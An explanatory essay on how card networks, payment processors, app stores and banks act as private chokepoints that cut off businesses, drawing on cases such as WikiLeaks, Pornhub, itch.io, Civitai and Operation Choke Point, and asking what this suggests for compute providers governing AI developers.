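# Payment networks, app stores and domain registrars as privately run regulatory chokepoints, and what their record predicts for compute providers

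## What is a private chokepoint, and why do governments and campaigners use one?

Almost every business reaches its customers through other companies. A bank holds its money, a card network processes its card payments, an app store or domain company helps customers find it, and a cloud host runs its software. Any of these suppliers can stop serving a customer, and some are so hard to replace that their refusal can shut a business out of its market. Governments and campaigners therefore press these suppliers to refuse service when they can't reach the business itself. In *What Payment Intermediaries Are Doing About Online Liability and Why It Matters*, MacCarthy (2010), a former Visa executive, recounts how card companies have acted against online gambling, child pornography, controlled drugs, tobacco sales and copyright infringement.

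Civitai, a website where people share AI image models and generate images with them, has lost a supplier in this way twice. In December 2023 it depended on the company OctoML, which took the prompts that Civitai's users typed and generated the images on Amazon's servers. Reporters found that OctoML executives had said some of those images "could be categorized as child pornography". According to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*, OctoML imposed a filter on sexual images and then dropped Civitai. OctoML cited its "commitment to ensuring the safe and responsible use of AI", but no court ruling. Within days Civitai told its users it had found a possible replacement.

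The second loss was more serious. In *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025), Civitai warned users that its card processor was about to leave, and the processor then left a day early. Civitai blamed payment companies that label AI image sites "high risk" when they allow mature content, even if it is legal and moderated. This explanation comes from Civitai rather than the processor, but the consequences are clear. Civitai turned to cryptocurrency and direct bank transfers while it looked for another processor, and in October Civitai (2025) announced card payments on a separate site built around safe-for-work material.

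An *intermediary* is a company that others need in order to reach customers, and a *cut-off* is its decision to end or suspend service to one of them. A *chokepoint* is an intermediary whose refusal is hard to get around because few substitutes exist. OctoML was an intermediary but hardly a chokepoint, since a rival could run the same models. Card processing comes much closer. The legal scholars Ronald Mann and Seth Belzley attribute this to concentration and high barriers to entry in the payments market, in a passage highlighted by Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship. How much of a chokepoint a supplier is also depends on the customer. A bakery that loses its card processor, for example, can presumably find another within a week.

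### Kraakman's gatekeepers

The theory behind private chokepoints predates the commercial internet. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they neither committed nor chiefly profited from, but could have prevented. The familiar examples were accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. Kraakman called penalties on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation "gatekeeper liability". For example, an accountant who faces a penalty refuses to sign a client's fraudulent accounts, and the fraud stalls without the signature.

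Kraakman set four conditions for using this approach, and Zittrain's *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (2006) applied them to the internet. Suppose a foreign website sells sleeping pills without a prescription and takes card payments, and a government wants the site's bank to drop it as a customer.

The misconduct has to be serious, and the penalties available in practice must be unable to deter it. The pill seller qualifies if it operates from a country that will not extradite its owner and keeps no assets where a court could seize them. There would be little reason to involve the bank if the police could arrest the owner.

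A legal duty to intervene makes sense only where private incentives to do so are missing or too weak. A bank earns a fee on each sale and bears none of the harm when a buyer takes an overdose. But MacCarthy notes that by 2008 both Visa and Mastercard had rules against submitting illegal transactions. Where a card network already enforces such a rule vigorously, a legal duty adds little.

The gatekeeper must also be able and willing to prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer prefers and whatever alternatives the market offers. If a second bank signs up the pill seller a few days after the first cuts it off, the seller loses only a few days' trade. Zittrain describes a failure of this kind in file-sharing. The US Supreme Court ruled against the file-sharing company Grokster in 2005, but the ruling had no practical effect on the spread of such software, because newer systems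 had no central service to shut down.

Finally, the law must be able to get the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at reasonable cost. A bank can ask a pharmacy for its licence at little cost, but finding out whether each buyer had a prescription would be expensive because a card payment doesn't show this.

Kraakman also considered the harm to innocent third parties, which complicates the pill example. A bank that faces a heavy fine for serving one illegal pharmacy, but loses only a modest fee by refusing a lawful one, has good reason to refuse both. Assaf Hamdani, whom Zittrain cites, argued more generally in 2002 that strict liability for online gatekeepers would deter too much.

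Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, raises a deeper objection to the theory. She argues that it treats the people a gatekeeper can shut out only as sources of misconduct, when they also have rights, including free expression and privacy. Civitai's complaint about its card processor was of this sort. The complaint may not be strong, given that 404 Media had seen users trying to make sexual images of real people without their consent, but Kraakman's four conditions provide no way to consider it.

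### Why aim at the supplier

The usual argument for regulating the internet through intermediaries is convenience. Intermediaries can find online wrongdoers more easily than governments can, and even a global payment company has local operations that a local government can regulate. Mann and Belzley call the intermediary the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. MacCarthy thinks the experience of the 2000s proved that payment companies can control specific illegal activities, but doesn't accept low cost as a sufficient reason to make them do it. MacCarthy argues that a legislature should first ask whether the market has failed, what the scheme would cost and achieve, and whether it is fair to put the burden on a party that did not commit the wrong.

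Campaigners turn to suppliers because they cannot prosecute anyone themselves, and a legislature may take years or say no. A supplier can act in an afternoon, and it has much less at stake than the target does. OctoML gave up one customer, while Civitai stood to lose the service that generated its images. That imbalance probably explains much of the tactic's appeal, and it holds whether or not the accusation against the target is true.

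### Four routes to a cut-off

A *court order or statute* leaves the intermediary no lawful choice but to comply. Kesari's survey of how intermediaries are used against cybercrime describes public bodies and private companies in the United States using civil court procedure to seize the domain names of counterfeiters and people who run networks of hijacked computers (botnets). The survey also covers the US Treasury's sanctions list, which the government uses to block payments to foreign cybercriminals.

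*Informal pressure*, also called jawboning, is an official's attempt to get a cut-off by request or threat when no law or court order requires one. The official might be a senator who writes to a company or a regulator who will soon inspect a bank. Campaigners and reporters can also bring about a cut-off, but they have no state power, so a cut-off that follows a newspaper story counts here as a decision under the intermediary's own policy.

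In an *industry agreement*, companies decide among themselves, or with an aggrieved industry, whom to refuse service. After the US Congress dropped the Stop Online Piracy Act in 2012, large internet firms carried out much of it anyway through unpublished "handshake agreements", according to Tusikov's *Chokepoints*.

The remaining cases come from an intermediary's *own policy*. The company decides that a customer is too risky, costly or distasteful, and relies on terms of service that the customer accepted at the start. OctoML's decision is an example, at least on the public evidence.

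That last qualification applies widely because the routes overlap. Even MacCarthy, a former insider well placed to separate them, lists laws, regulations, pressure and notions of corporate responsibility together when explaining why payment companies acted against illegal trade. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported that Civitai cited both payment processors and new legislation when it banned models that imitate real people. Civitai had already changed its rules before that ban, telling users it needed the changes just to open talks with specialist processors, but its existing processor left anyway.

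Pressure can also pass down a chain of suppliers, so the people affected may not see where it started. A second AI image site, Tensor.Art, restricted pornographic models and models of celebrities because of pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. A user whose model disappeared saw only Tensor.Art's policy. The processors may have been responding to a card network or a regulator, or acting on their own.

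Governments sometimes regulate through private contracts. *The New Gatekeepers* describes regulatory schemes in which large firms must reserve a right to inspect the businesses they deal with and must punish any violations they find. Those businesses see a contract term, though a regulator required it. At the opposite extreme, the review in Jotwell concerns institutions that seem to act against their own commercial interests but are in fact yielding to hidden authority. A company's stated reason for a cut-off is therefore weak evidence of its cause. Proving informal pressure requires further evidence, such as a letter, an email or testimony.

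These routes give the target different protection. A judge needs legal grounds to issue an order and can strike down a statute. In 2004 a federal court in Pennsylvania held that a state law requiring internet providers to block child pornography sites violated the First Amendment, the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech. An official who instead telephones a company needs no vote and writes no rule for a court to review. *The New Gatekeepers* warns that badly designed private enforcement can create a large area of unaccountable authority. That danger is surely greater where no written scheme exists.

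### Denying access and watching

An intermediary can help a government by refusing to serve a customer, or by continuing to serve the customer and reporting what it sees.

In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) built a theory of state power on this difference. They start from the premise that global networks tend to grow *hubs*, points that carry an outsized share of the traffic. A service becomes more valuable as its membership grows, so new members prefer to join where others already are, and anyone who wants to leave has to persuade many others to leave too. SWIFT, the cooperative through which banks send each other payment instructions, carried its first message in 1977, when about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016 it connected some 11,000 institutions and carried more than 6.5 billion messages a year. Its founders wanted to replace the telex and did not plan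 the political leverage that resulted.

A government with authority over a hub can collect information from what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the *panopticon effect*. It can also limit or punish other parties' use of the hub, which they call the *chokepoint effect*. For either, the government needs domestic laws and institutions that let it give the relevant order, even if the hub is on its territory. These may allow it to collect information but not to deny access. On Farrell and Newman's account, the United States and its allies could do both in financial messaging if they agreed. The United States could monitor internet communications without its allies' consent, but it had no domestic institutions for cutting other states out of the network.

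Farrell and Newman write about states coercing other states, but the distinction also applies to a bank and its customer. Kraakman had already drawn a similar distinction between *bouncers*, gatekeepers who turn away parties that fail a simple test, and *whistleblowers*, who alert the authorities. Kraakman's third type, the *chaperone*, monitors and steers a client over a long relationship. Rules against money laundering rely heavily on reporting, and they inspired a proposal by Gadinis and Mangels that *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) examines. The proposed duty would require gatekeepers to report clients they suspect of wrongdoing, but would not require them to disrupt the conduct.

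Monitoring customers and cutting them off can conflict. A customer who has been cut off leaves no more records with that supplier and may move to one that keeps none, so an investigator may want a suspicious account kept open while a campaigner wants it closed. Monitoring also burdens everyone who uses the service, most of whom have done nothing wrong, whereas a cut-off burdens the customer who loses it.

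### Why the question now reaches compute providers

Companies that rent out computing power for AI, known as *compute providers*, seem to occupy a similar position. Training and running the most capable models takes data centres with tens of thousands of specialised chips, which cost so much to build that many developers rent them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that compute providers act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers by keeping records, verifying what customers do and, in some cases, restricting their access. The paper compares them to banks, which must keep records and check customers' identities under money-laundering rules. The comparison is imperfect because some leading AI firms run their own data centres, and others have close partnerships with the provider that would have to police them, as OpenAI had with Microsoft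 and Anthropic had with Amazon and Google when the paper was written. Kraakman's third condition requires a gatekeeper that can and will refuse, and a cloud company with a few very large AI customers may be able to cut one off but have very little wish to.

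## How do card networks cut off a merchant?

Visa and Mastercard usually have no contract with the merchants that take their cards, so they exclude a merchant by putting pressure on the bank that does. A cloud company can drop a customer directly, by ending its own contract with them.

### The payment chain

Suppose a player uses a Mastercard to buy a $20 game from an online store. The store sends the card details to its *acquirer*, the bank that connects a merchant to the card networks and answers to them for the merchant's conduct. The acquirer forwards the request to Mastercard, which routes it to the *issuer*, the bank that gave the player the card. The issuer checks the account and sends its approval back the same way. Later the issuer pays the acquirer the $20, less a fee, through the network. The acquirer takes its own fee and pays the store the rest.

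The player has a contract with the issuer, the store has one with the acquirer, and Mastercard licenses both banks. Many small sellers are further removed from the network, because *payment processors* such as Stripe and PayPal sign up merchants in bulk and submit their sales through an acquirer. A developer who sells through the games store itch.io therefore depends on itch.io, a processor, an acquirer and a network, and any of the four can stop the sale.

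### Rules and fines

The central rule is Rule 5.12.7 in Mastercard's June 2025 rulebook (Mastercard, 2025). It bars any transaction that is illegal or that, "in the sole discretion of the Corporation", may damage Mastercard's goodwill or reflect badly on its trademarks. A sale must fully comply with the laws that apply to the acquirer, the issuer, the merchant and the cardholder. The rule also bars the sale of products and images that are "patently offensive" and lack "serious artistic value", such as images of non-consensual sex or the sexual exploitation of a minor, and it extends to any other material that Mastercard deems unacceptable.

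Mastercard can charge an acquirer $200,000 for each merchant that breaks the rule. If the acquirer can prove the violation began less than 80 days before Mastercard's notice, it may owe $2,500 a day instead. Mastercard can also order an audit at the acquirer's expense. Acquirers can pass fines on to the merchant, according to LegitScript, a company that monitors merchants for banks. Visa runs a similar programme.

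Under Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures* (2025), a complaint about a merchant may come from the police or another government agency, a copyright holder, an industry group, a cardholder or some other "stakeholder", a word broad enough to include a campaign group. Mastercard confirms that the merchant accepts its cards, looks for a violation and, if it finds one, notifies the acquirer. The acquirer normally has five business days to send the merchant's contract, up to a year of monthly sales figures and a plan to correct the problem.

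If a government body started the case, the acquirer has only two business days. An official can therefore start this process without a court order, although Mastercard still decides whether the merchant broke a rule. The merchant gets no hearing and has to rely on its acquirer to argue its case.

Mastercard also reduces fines for acquirers that act quickly. An acquirer that pays an approved firm to monitor the merchant continuously, and stops the violation within two business days of Mastercard finding it, can have 75% of the fine waived. An acquirer that acts as quickly without such monitoring can have 25% waived. After two business days, neither discount is available. An acquirer that finds and stops the violation before Mastercard notices it may pay nothing.

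### The shared list of terminated merchants

An acquirer that drops a merchant for a serious violation must also warn other acquirers. Mastercard runs a database for this called MATCH (Mastercard Alert to Control High-risk Merchants), and Visa runs one called VMSS. Mastercard requires every acquirer to search MATCH before signing a merchant, and to add a merchant within five days of deciding to terminate it on one of the listed grounds.

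Those grounds include fraud, illegal transactions and submitting payments that were not real sales between the merchant and a cardholder. They also include violations of Mastercard's standards on prohibited transactions, according to Stripe's *Terminated merchant files*, a guide for the processor's users. A lawful business can therefore be listed alongside fraudsters for selling something "brand-damaging".

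A merchant can qualify for listing on its dispute figures alone. Stripe gives the example of a business that makes 125 Mastercard sales in a month. Customers dispute six of them, worth $6,250 in total. The dispute rate is 4.8%, above the 1% limit, and the disputed amount is above the $5,000 minimum. An acquirer that then terminates the business must list it, even if the business later wins every dispute.

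An entry lasts five years and names the owners as well as the company. A search can match on an owner's name, address, telephone number or email, including similar spellings, so an owner is unlikely to avoid a match by registering a new company. In most cases, the acquirer that made an entry can remove it only if the entry was a mistake.

Mastercard expressly allows acquirers to sign a merchant that is on the list, but Stripe reports that most processors reject listed businesses automatically. A network can therefore keep a merchant out of the card system without ordering every acquirer to refuse it.

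### Why acquirers refuse lawful businesses

An acquirer earns little from a typical small merchant and can lose a great deal. Suppose a lawful adult-video site has $1 million a year in card sales, and the acquirer keeps 0.5% of this, or $5,000, after other costs. The sales and margin are invented, but the $200,000 fine used here is Mastercard's. If the chance of a single fine is 2.5% a year, the expected loss is also $5,000, and the acquirer makes no profit on average. With the full 75% discount, the fine falls to $50,000 and the acquirer breaks even at a 10% chance. An acquirer may therefore refuse a site even if it thinks the site is honest.

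The acquirer could reduce the risk by inspecting the site, but inspection costs money too. Mastercard permits online adult content, gambling, pharmacies, tobacco, cryptocurrency and several other trades on condition that the acquirer registers each merchant, at $500 a year, and vouches for it. For an adult site where users upload material, the acquirer must certify that the site checks every uploader's identity and reviews everything before publication. Much of this work is the same for a small site as for a large one, so acquirers have the least reason to keep small sites.

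It is cheaper for processors to refuse a whole category of merchants. Kraakman worried about this kind of harm to innocent third parties. Officials can make it worse by telling banks which categories to distrust, as critics accused US regulators of doing in Operation Choke Point from 2013. Merchants can find that no mainstream processor will take them even if the card networks haven't banned their trade.

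### WikiLeaks, 2010

On 28 November 2010 WikiLeaks, a donation-funded publisher of leaked documents, began releasing US diplomatic cables. US officials condemned the release. By 7 December PayPal, Mastercard and Visa had all stopped processing donations to WikiLeaks, and Amazon had already stopped hosting its site. No court had ordered anyone to stop the payments. PayPal cited a State Department letter that described WikiLeaks' conduct as illegal, but the department had addressed the letter to WikiLeaks, not to PayPal.

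WikiLeaks did not change what it published. It turned to Bitcoin and to sympathetic organisations that could still collect money for it, but in October 2011 it suspended publishing to raise funds, saying that the blockade had cut its revenue by 95%. That figure came with an appeal for donations, so it may be too high. WikiLeaks later resumed publishing.

The most successful legal challenge targeted an acquirer in Iceland. DataCell, which collected donations for WikiLeaks, sued Valitor, the firm that had connected it to the card networks. In April 2013 Iceland's Supreme Court held that Valitor had broken its contract and had to reopen the payment gateway. DataCell could win this case because it had a contract with Valitor, which it did not have with Visa or Mastercard.

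### Pornhub, December 2020

The accusation against Pornhub was far more specific. On 4 December 2020 the *New York Times* columnist Nicholas Kristof described videos of child abuse and rape on the site. He told the story of Serena Fleites, whose boyfriend had uploaded, without her knowledge, sexual videos of her made when she was in her early teens. Visa and Mastercard stopped payments on Pornhub six days later. The request came from a newspaper and from campaigners who had pursued the site for months, not from a regulator or a court.

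On 8 December, Pornhub limited uploads to verified users. This came before the cut-off, so the column and the threat of losing payments must have had some effect by themselves. On 14 December, four days after the cut-off, it took down every video from an unverified uploader, which was most of its library. Its owner, MindGeek, soon regained Visa service for other sites that carried only professional studio material. Pornhub itself stayed online because it was free to watch and earned money from advertising.

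In 2021 Mastercard drew on the case to write rules for every adult site that takes its cards. Under the current *Security Rules and Procedures*, a site must verify the age and identity of everyone who uploads material, and review all material before it appears. Uploaders must hold written consent from each person shown. The site must resolve complaints within seven business days and remove illegal material immediately. Anyone shown in a video can ask for its removal, and if the site disputes a claim that consent was legally void, it must pay for a neutral body to decide. Each month the site must send its acquirer a list of all material flagged as possibly illegal.

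No legislature voted on these rules, but they apply in every country where an adult site wants to take Mastercard. They are much more precise than the term "brand-damaging", so a site that wants to comply can read what it has to do, unlike the merchants in the other cases here.

### The Fleites lawsuit

Fleites sued MindGeek and Visa in June 2021. Visa asked the court to dismiss the claims against it, arguing that it had no substantial influence over how MindGeek ran its sites. In July 2022 Judge Cormac Carney refused in part. He pointed to the December 2020 suspension and wrote that Visa "quite literally did force MindGeek to operate differently" (quoted in Fox Business' *Lawsuit accusing Pornhub parent Mindgeek of monetizing child pornography can move forward*). Visa's earlier cut-off had become evidence that it could have acted sooner.

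Visa had warned that the suit would "upend the financial and payment industries", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Visa must face claims it profited from Pornhub video of child* (2022). Within a week of the ruling, Visa made another cut-off when its chief executive announced that MindGeek's advertising arm, TrafficJunky, could no longer accept Visa cards. The executive said that Visa disagreed with the decision but was suspending TrafficJunky "based on the court's decision" (Washington Times, 2022). Mastercard also suspended TrafficJunky. Visa was more open about its reason than companies usually are, citing legal risk while denying that it had done anything wrong.

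In September 2025 Judge Wesley Hsu, who had taken over the case, dismissed all the claims against Visa, as the law firm Buchalter's *Fleites v. Visa Inc* (2025) reported. The plaintiffs filed new allegations, and on 9 July 2026 Hsu ruled that Visa must face claims under the federal Trafficking Victims Protection Reauthorization Act and California's Unfair Competition Law. He reasoned that Visa had "enabled MindGeek to monetize trafficking content", according to Payments Dive, a trade news site.

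Reports of the July ruling seem to conflict about conspiracy, but both are probably right. Payments Dive reported that Hsu permanently dismissed a claim of civil conspiracy, while McGrady (2026), in *Court*, quoted the judge as finding an allegation that "sufficiently demonstrates conspiracy". The passage McGrady quoted concerns a conspiracy to violate the trafficking statute, which would be a separate claim from the general one Hsu dismissed.

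None of these rulings found that Visa did what the plaintiffs allege, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case has to assume the allegations are true. The plaintiffs still have to prove, for instance, their allegation that Visa excused MindGeek from its normal standards because MindGeek brought in so many transactions. In a separate ruling the same day, Hsu dismissed the claims against the hedge funds that had lent money to MindGeek, as Law360's *Visa Can't Escape Claims It Helped Monetize Child Porn* reported.

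The suit still gives a cautious network reason to drop a merchant after a serious complaint. In 2022 Carney tied Visa's possible liability to its decision to keep serving MindGeek, VICE reported, so each payment a network processes after such a complaint may count against it in court. A merchant that loses service has much less to sue over, because it has no contract with the network and Mastercard's rulebook leaves brand damage to Mastercard's sole discretion. A network therefore risks years of litigation over child abuse if it wrongly keeps a guilty merchant, but only some lost fees if it wrongly drops an innocent one. Visa would face this imbalance even if it eventually won the Fleites case, because it would have spent more than five years defending itself.

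There is a good argument for accepting some of that pressure. Visa could see complaints about MindGeek, could stop its payments in a day, and earned fees in the meantime. Fleites could do none of this, and without potential liability Visa would have had little financial reason to act before a newspaper embarrassed it. But networks face the same pressure over merchants that have done nothing illegal, and they often can't easily tell which merchants those are.

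### Steam and itch.io, July 2025

The dispute over games began with *No Mercy*, a game with themes of sexual violence that itch.io briefly carried and then banned in April 2025. On 11 July, Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against the sexualisation of women and girls, published an open letter to PayPal, Visa, Mastercard, Discover, Paysafe and the Japan Credit Bureau. The group urged them to stop processing payments for platforms that hosted games with themes of rape, incest and child sexual abuse, 404 Media reported.

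Steam, the largest store for PC games, banned "certain kinds of adult content" four days later. On 23 July, twelve days after the letter, itch.io hid every game marked as adult from its search and browse pages. Notebookcheck put the number at more than 20,000.

Both stores complied before losing payment services, but in different ways. Valve, which owns Steam, approves each product page before it appears, so it could pick out particular games and notify their developers. It told 404 Media that without payment methods, customers could not buy its other games either. itch.io lets anyone publish and has over 2 million product pages. In *Update on NSFW content* (2025), it explained that it couldn't rely on users' own labels to find the offending games, so it hid all the adult ones without warning creators. It also called itself a small company with "limited ability to 'push back'". If it had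 lost PayPal, it could not have paid many of its creators, including those who had never made an adult game.

On 31 July itch.io began to list free adult games again. According to GamingOnLinux's *itch.io to reindex free adult content* (2025), paid ones would return more slowly while it looked for other payment processors. It had already stopped accepting Stripe payments for adult material, and it removed some pages permanently. Since a free game can be as illegal as a paid one, itch.io evidently did not think it had been hosting thousands of illegal games.

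Mastercard denied responsibility in *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (1 August 2025), saying that it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions on the stores. It said "we allow all lawful purchases on our network" and that merchants must have controls to keep out unlawful ones. The networks usually say that they police illegality and leave judgments of taste to others.

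Valve gave a different account the same day, which GamingOnLinux published in *Mastercard release a statement about game stores, payment processors and adult content* (2025). Valve said it had asked to speak to Mastercard directly, but Mastercard spoke only to the processors and their acquiring banks. Valve told the processors that its policy since 2018 had been to try to distribute legal games. The processors rejected this, citing Rule 5.12.7 and the risk to Mastercard's brand.

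Mastercard and Valve may both be telling the truth. Mastercard may never have looked at a game, and a processor that feared a $200,000 fine may have read the rule more broadly than Mastercard would have. Valve's account of Mastercard's role is second-hand, and a processor has an interest in blaming the network for an unpopular decision. A formal violation notice from Mastercard to one of the acquirers would show that the network had acted, but no such notice is public.

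The broader claim that Mastercard allows all lawful purchases is harder to defend, because its own rule prohibits more than illegal sales. The words "patently offensive" and "serious artistic value" resemble the American legal test for obscenity, under which a court also has to consider the work's literary, political and scientific value. Mastercard decides for itself what violates its rule, and the final clause lets it reject anything else it finds unacceptable. The Pornhub case fits the networks' account fairly well, since the complaint concerned real crimes against real people. In the games case, Valve says the processors were told that its store's standard was legality and replied that this wasn't enough.

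The US government later took the merchants' side. Beckers (2026) reports in *Directeur FTC keurt blokkade voor de aanschaf van bepaalde games af* that by the end of March 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, had written to PayPal, Mastercard and others to warn them against denying people access to goods and services. In 2015, by contrast, a county sheriff in Illinois had written to Visa and Mastercard to get them to drop the classified-advertising site Backpage. Payment companies can now expect official pressure both to drop merchants and to keep them.

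### Civitai, 2025

Civitai, like Pornhub, had already tightened its rules when it lost card payments in May. Nobody has identified an outside complainant. If Civitai is right about its processor's reasons, the processor was refusing a whole category of business, which would explain why the new rules did not help.

Mastercard's rules for adult sites help explain why a replacement was hard to find. An acquirer that registered Civitai as an adult site would have to certify that uploaders held written consent from every person depicted. A model trained to imitate a celebrity would not meet that requirement unless the celebrity had agreed. The rules also call for review of all uploaded material before publication, a heavy burden for a site whose users can produce new images in seconds. In the same week that it lost card payments, Civitai announced a ban on models of real people, which removed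 the consent obstacle but did not address the review requirement.

The same rules would explain why Civitai brought back card payments in October on a separate site. Mastercard requires acquirers to record every web address from which a merchant may submit sales, and to register each address that sells adult content. A safe-for-work site with its own address lets an acquirer process Civitai's card payments without having to vouch for the adult images.

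## Did Operation Choke Point and other measured cut-offs stop their targets?

A few well-known cases, such as Civitai regaining card payments within five months and WikiLeaks returning to publishing, can't show how cut-off businesses usually fare. Better evidence comes from Operation Choke Point, a US Justice Department campaign against consumer fraud that led banks to drop many customers from 2013 onwards. Using bank records, economists found that 26 online payday lenders stopped lending when they lost their bank accounts. They also found that gun dealers, tobacco sellers and other firms whose banks cut back their loans mostly borrowed from another bank.

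### The operation

A company that takes money directly from customers' bank accounts needs a bank to submit the withdrawals. In the United States these go through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), a bank transfer network separate from the card networks. Many merchants reach the network through a payment processor, so a bank may submit withdrawals for thousands of merchants it has never dealt with. In November 2012 lawyers in the Justice Department's consumer protection branch proposed investigating banks and processors that ignored signs of fraud by merchants, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *The FDIC's Role in Operation Choke Point and Supervisory Approach to Institutions* (2015). One common sign is a high rate of withdrawals that customers say they never authorised.

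The lawyers who proposed Operation Choke Point expected the investigation itself to change what banks did. Their proposal, quoted in the House Oversight Committee's *The Department of Justice's "Operation Choke Point"* (2014), predicted that banks would be "sensitive" to the risk of a federal investigation and would "scrutinize immediately" their relationships.

Between February and August 2013, the Justice Department issued 60 subpoenas, 20 of them to banks supervised by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The department didn't need a judge's approval because a 1989 law lets it demand documents when it suspects fraud "affecting a federally insured financial institution".

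The department enclosed FDIC guidance on payment processors with many of the subpoenas. A footnote in the guidance named trades that might carry a higher risk of fraud, including payday lending, pornography and online sales of tobacco or firearms. The FDIC had published a longer list in one of its journals in the summer of 2011. The list's 30 categories included both Ponzi schemes and lawful trades such as coin dealing, fireworks, dating services and ammunition. The FDIC withdrew the list and the footnote in July 2014.

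By July 2015 the Justice Department had sued three banks and had told most of the institutions it subpoenaed that it had finished reviewing them. Most of the operation's effect must therefore have come from banks it never sued. Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina, one of the three, paid more than $1 million in 2014 over its dealings with a processor that served online payday lenders, some of which had taken money from customers' accounts without permission. The bank had earned about $800,000 in fees from the processor, according to The Intercept's *More Trump Populism*, so the penalty, unusually, exceeded what the bank had earned.

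Members of Congress began to object in August 2013, after a newspaper reported on the subpoenas. Payday lenders also sued the FDIC. In August 2017, under a new administration, the Justice Department told Congress that the operation was over and "will not be undertaken again".

### What the documents support

Critics describe the operation as a campaign to drive lawful but unpopular trades out of banking. Their best evidence is the department's own memos. In September 2013 officials reported that many banks had stopped processing payments for internet payday lenders, and called this "a significant accomplishment". They recognised that banks might have dropped legitimate lenders too, but wrote that this shouldn't change their plans. Solving the problem, they wrote, "should be left to legitimate lenders themselves", who could try to convince the banks that their business was lawful. According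 to the House committee's staff, the department's settlement proposals also included bans on dealing with whole categories of lawful financial business.

The staff also objected to the legal basis. Congress had passed the 1989 law against people who defraud banks, but the department was pursuing merchants who defrauded consumers. To connect the two, officials argued that serving a fraudulent merchant exposes a bank to risk, and that this risk "affects" the bank. They admitted in the same memo that the banks under investigation had "not suffered any actual losses".

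The staff also published letters in which banks closed the accounts of payday lenders and other money businesses. They wrote that the banks had explicitly blamed Operation Choke Point, but none of the passages they quoted from four of the letters mentions the operation. Bank of America mentioned "current regulatory trends", and Hancock Bank mentioned the scrutiny that regulators required. Bank of Hawaii cited the cost of serving such customers, and Fifth Third Bank said the industry was outside its risk tolerance.

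Internal FDIC emails are more damaging, at least on payday lending. *Newly Unsealed Documents Show Top FDIC Officials Running Operation Choke Point* (Michel, 2018), by a critic at the conservative Heritage Foundation, quotes court papers from the payday lenders' lawsuit. In late 2010 or early 2011, a senior official told the agency's regional directors that any bank found helping payday lenders should submit a plan to leave the business. The director of the Atlanta region wrote to a colleague, "I literally cannot stand payday lending." But the instruction came well before the Justice Department's proposal, so it is evidence of a separate FDIC campaign at least as much as of Operation Choke Point.

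Defenders say Operation Choke Point was an ordinary anti-fraud programme that lobbyists misrepresented, and they rely heavily on the FDIC's inspector general. His auditors interviewed 106 current and former FDIC staff, spoke to executives at 19 banks and reviewed how the agency had treated 23 banks. They concluded that the FDIC's part in the operation had been "inconsequential". Two FDIC lawyers had together spent about 50 hours on it. The auditors found no case among the 23 banks in which the FDIC had pressed a bank to refuse a customer on the high-risk list, except for payday lenders.

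FDIC staff told the auditors that they had taken the list's categories from the payments industry. To check this, the auditors read the policies of six companies, including Visa, Mastercard and PayPal, and found that every category except coin dealers and government grants was high-risk or banned at one or more of them. Regulators had largely repeated a judgment that private companies had already made, but their list still mattered because a bank can ignore PayPal's view of fireworks sellers more safely than its own supervisor's. American Banker's *FDIC Still Facing Heat Despite Efforts to Calm Choke Point Waters* reports that the FDIC's chairman, Martin Gruenberg, told the House that the list had led banks to think they should end relationships, and called this a "failure" by the agency.

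The most disputed claim concerns guns. House staff cited a Miami firearms dealer whose bank had dropped his online business in April 2014. *The Myth of Operation Choke Point*, in The Regulatory Review, summarises the law professor Dru Stevenson's argument that gun lobbyists built a false story on the appearance of firearms in the 2011 list. Stevenson points out that banks have their own reasons to be wary of gun dealers, many of whom trade in cash and second-hand goods, which makes money laundering easier. The Intercept accuses payment processors of deliberately refusing harmless customers to discredit the operation. It reports that a processors' trade group warned congressional staff that its members would start cutting off "things liberals like, like birth control". One condom company was refused payment services, but that alone doesn't prove the motive.

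Both accounts are partly right. Officials pressured banks over payday lenders, and the Justice Department accepted that some lawful lenders would suffer. The subpoenas also uncovered crime, as the department acknowledged in the letter that ended the operation. The evidence that officials told banks to drop gun dealers is weak, but a banker who received a subpoena with "firearms sales" in the enclosed guidance might have dropped them without being told. The critics have had more political success, and a 2025 presidential order on fair banking adopted their account.

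### The payday lenders

A payday loan is a small loan, typically around $500, that the borrower repays from the next pay cheque at an annual interest rate of several hundred per cent or more. An online lender needs a bank to send the money to the borrower's account through ACH and later withdraw the repayment the same way.

In *Payday borrowing and household outcomes*, Baugh (2015) examined what happened when online payday lenders lost their banks. Using bank and card transactions that a budgeting service collected from its users, Baugh identified 39 of these lenders and the dates on which 26 of them stopped lending. Most stopped within two months from August 2013.

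Customers of the closed lenders might have switched to the 13 that were still open. To find out, Baugh used *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change over the same period in an unaffected group. Customers of the closed lenders cut their borrowing by $200 a month, from about $250 to about $50. But customers of the surviving lenders also cut theirs, from about $180 to about $100. If the first group would otherwise have cut back by the same $80, the closures account for the other $120. After adjusting for income and for fixed differences between households, Baugh estimated that the closures reduced the first group's borrowing by $109 a month, or 43% of its earlier level, for at least a year and a half.

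The fall was steepest in states that ban payday lending. Customers there went from borrowing about $250 a month to about $10, because hardly any lenders willing to break state law were still in business. Households that lost a lender did not obviously suffer. They bounced 18% fewer cheques than before and spent about 3% more on their cards.

This is the clearest measured success for a payment cut-off, and it supports the defenders' account of which lenders the operation hit. The lenders that closed had ignored state rules that the survivors followed, such as California's $255 limit on payday loans. The three largest lenders in the data survived. In the first half of 2013, the 13 survivors had made about 80% of the loans that Baugh counted, so the operation removed much of the illegal fringe but left most of the online trade in place.

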